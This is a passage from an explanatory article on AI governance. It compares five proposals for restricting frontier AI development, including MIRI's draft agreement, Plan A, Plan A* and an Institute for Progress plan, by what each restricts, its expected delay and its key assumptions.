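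Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish more about what drives AI progress, but they ask for much less than Plan A does. Companies would share general trends voluntarily and could keep important breakthroughs secret from China. Their plan would also try to extend the American lead, to give the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger negotiating position. Plan A would give up much of that lead in exchange for an agreement.

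The proposal includes no estimate of how long a delay it would produce, and it might not produce one. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, its total use of chips for such research hardly fell, because it used more of them for other models. If the new work also makes AI more capable, redirecting chips changes the direction of progress more than its speed. To slow progress, the government would have to make sure the chips went to safety research or customers and stayed there.

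Under this plan, a government could start immediately and keep its options open. Its inspectors and verification technology would also be useful for the other four proposals. The risk is that automated research accelerates before officials have agreed on a threshold, or that companies dispute whether they have crossed it.

### The five proposals side by side

The last column gives the assumption that matters most for whether each proposal would work as intended.

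| Proposal | What it restricts | What it leaves free | Expected delay | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored clusters and research towards superintelligence | Existing models, small training runs and AI for specific tasks | Potentially decades | Better methods would wear away chip limits, and governments can detect most banned research |
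| Plan A | Capability, through a rising ceiling, and selected methods | Growth in monitored compute, and publication of almost all research | About 10 years, from 2030 to 2040 | Governments can find nearly all chips and agree quickly on which methods to ban |
| Plan A\* | The supply of compute | Research into better methods | 15–30 years "in many worlds" | Research slows sharply when chips are scarce |
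| felipecalerof's cap and tax | Research compute, with a limit on single training runs as a backstop | Ideas, publication and most services to customers | No fixed length; adjusted as risks become clearer | Inspectors can tell research from customer service |
| Institute for Progress plan | Nothing at first; later, resources for the riskiest research | Most research and all use of existing AI | None stated | Officials can recognise dangerous automation in time, and the redirected chips don't speed up other research |
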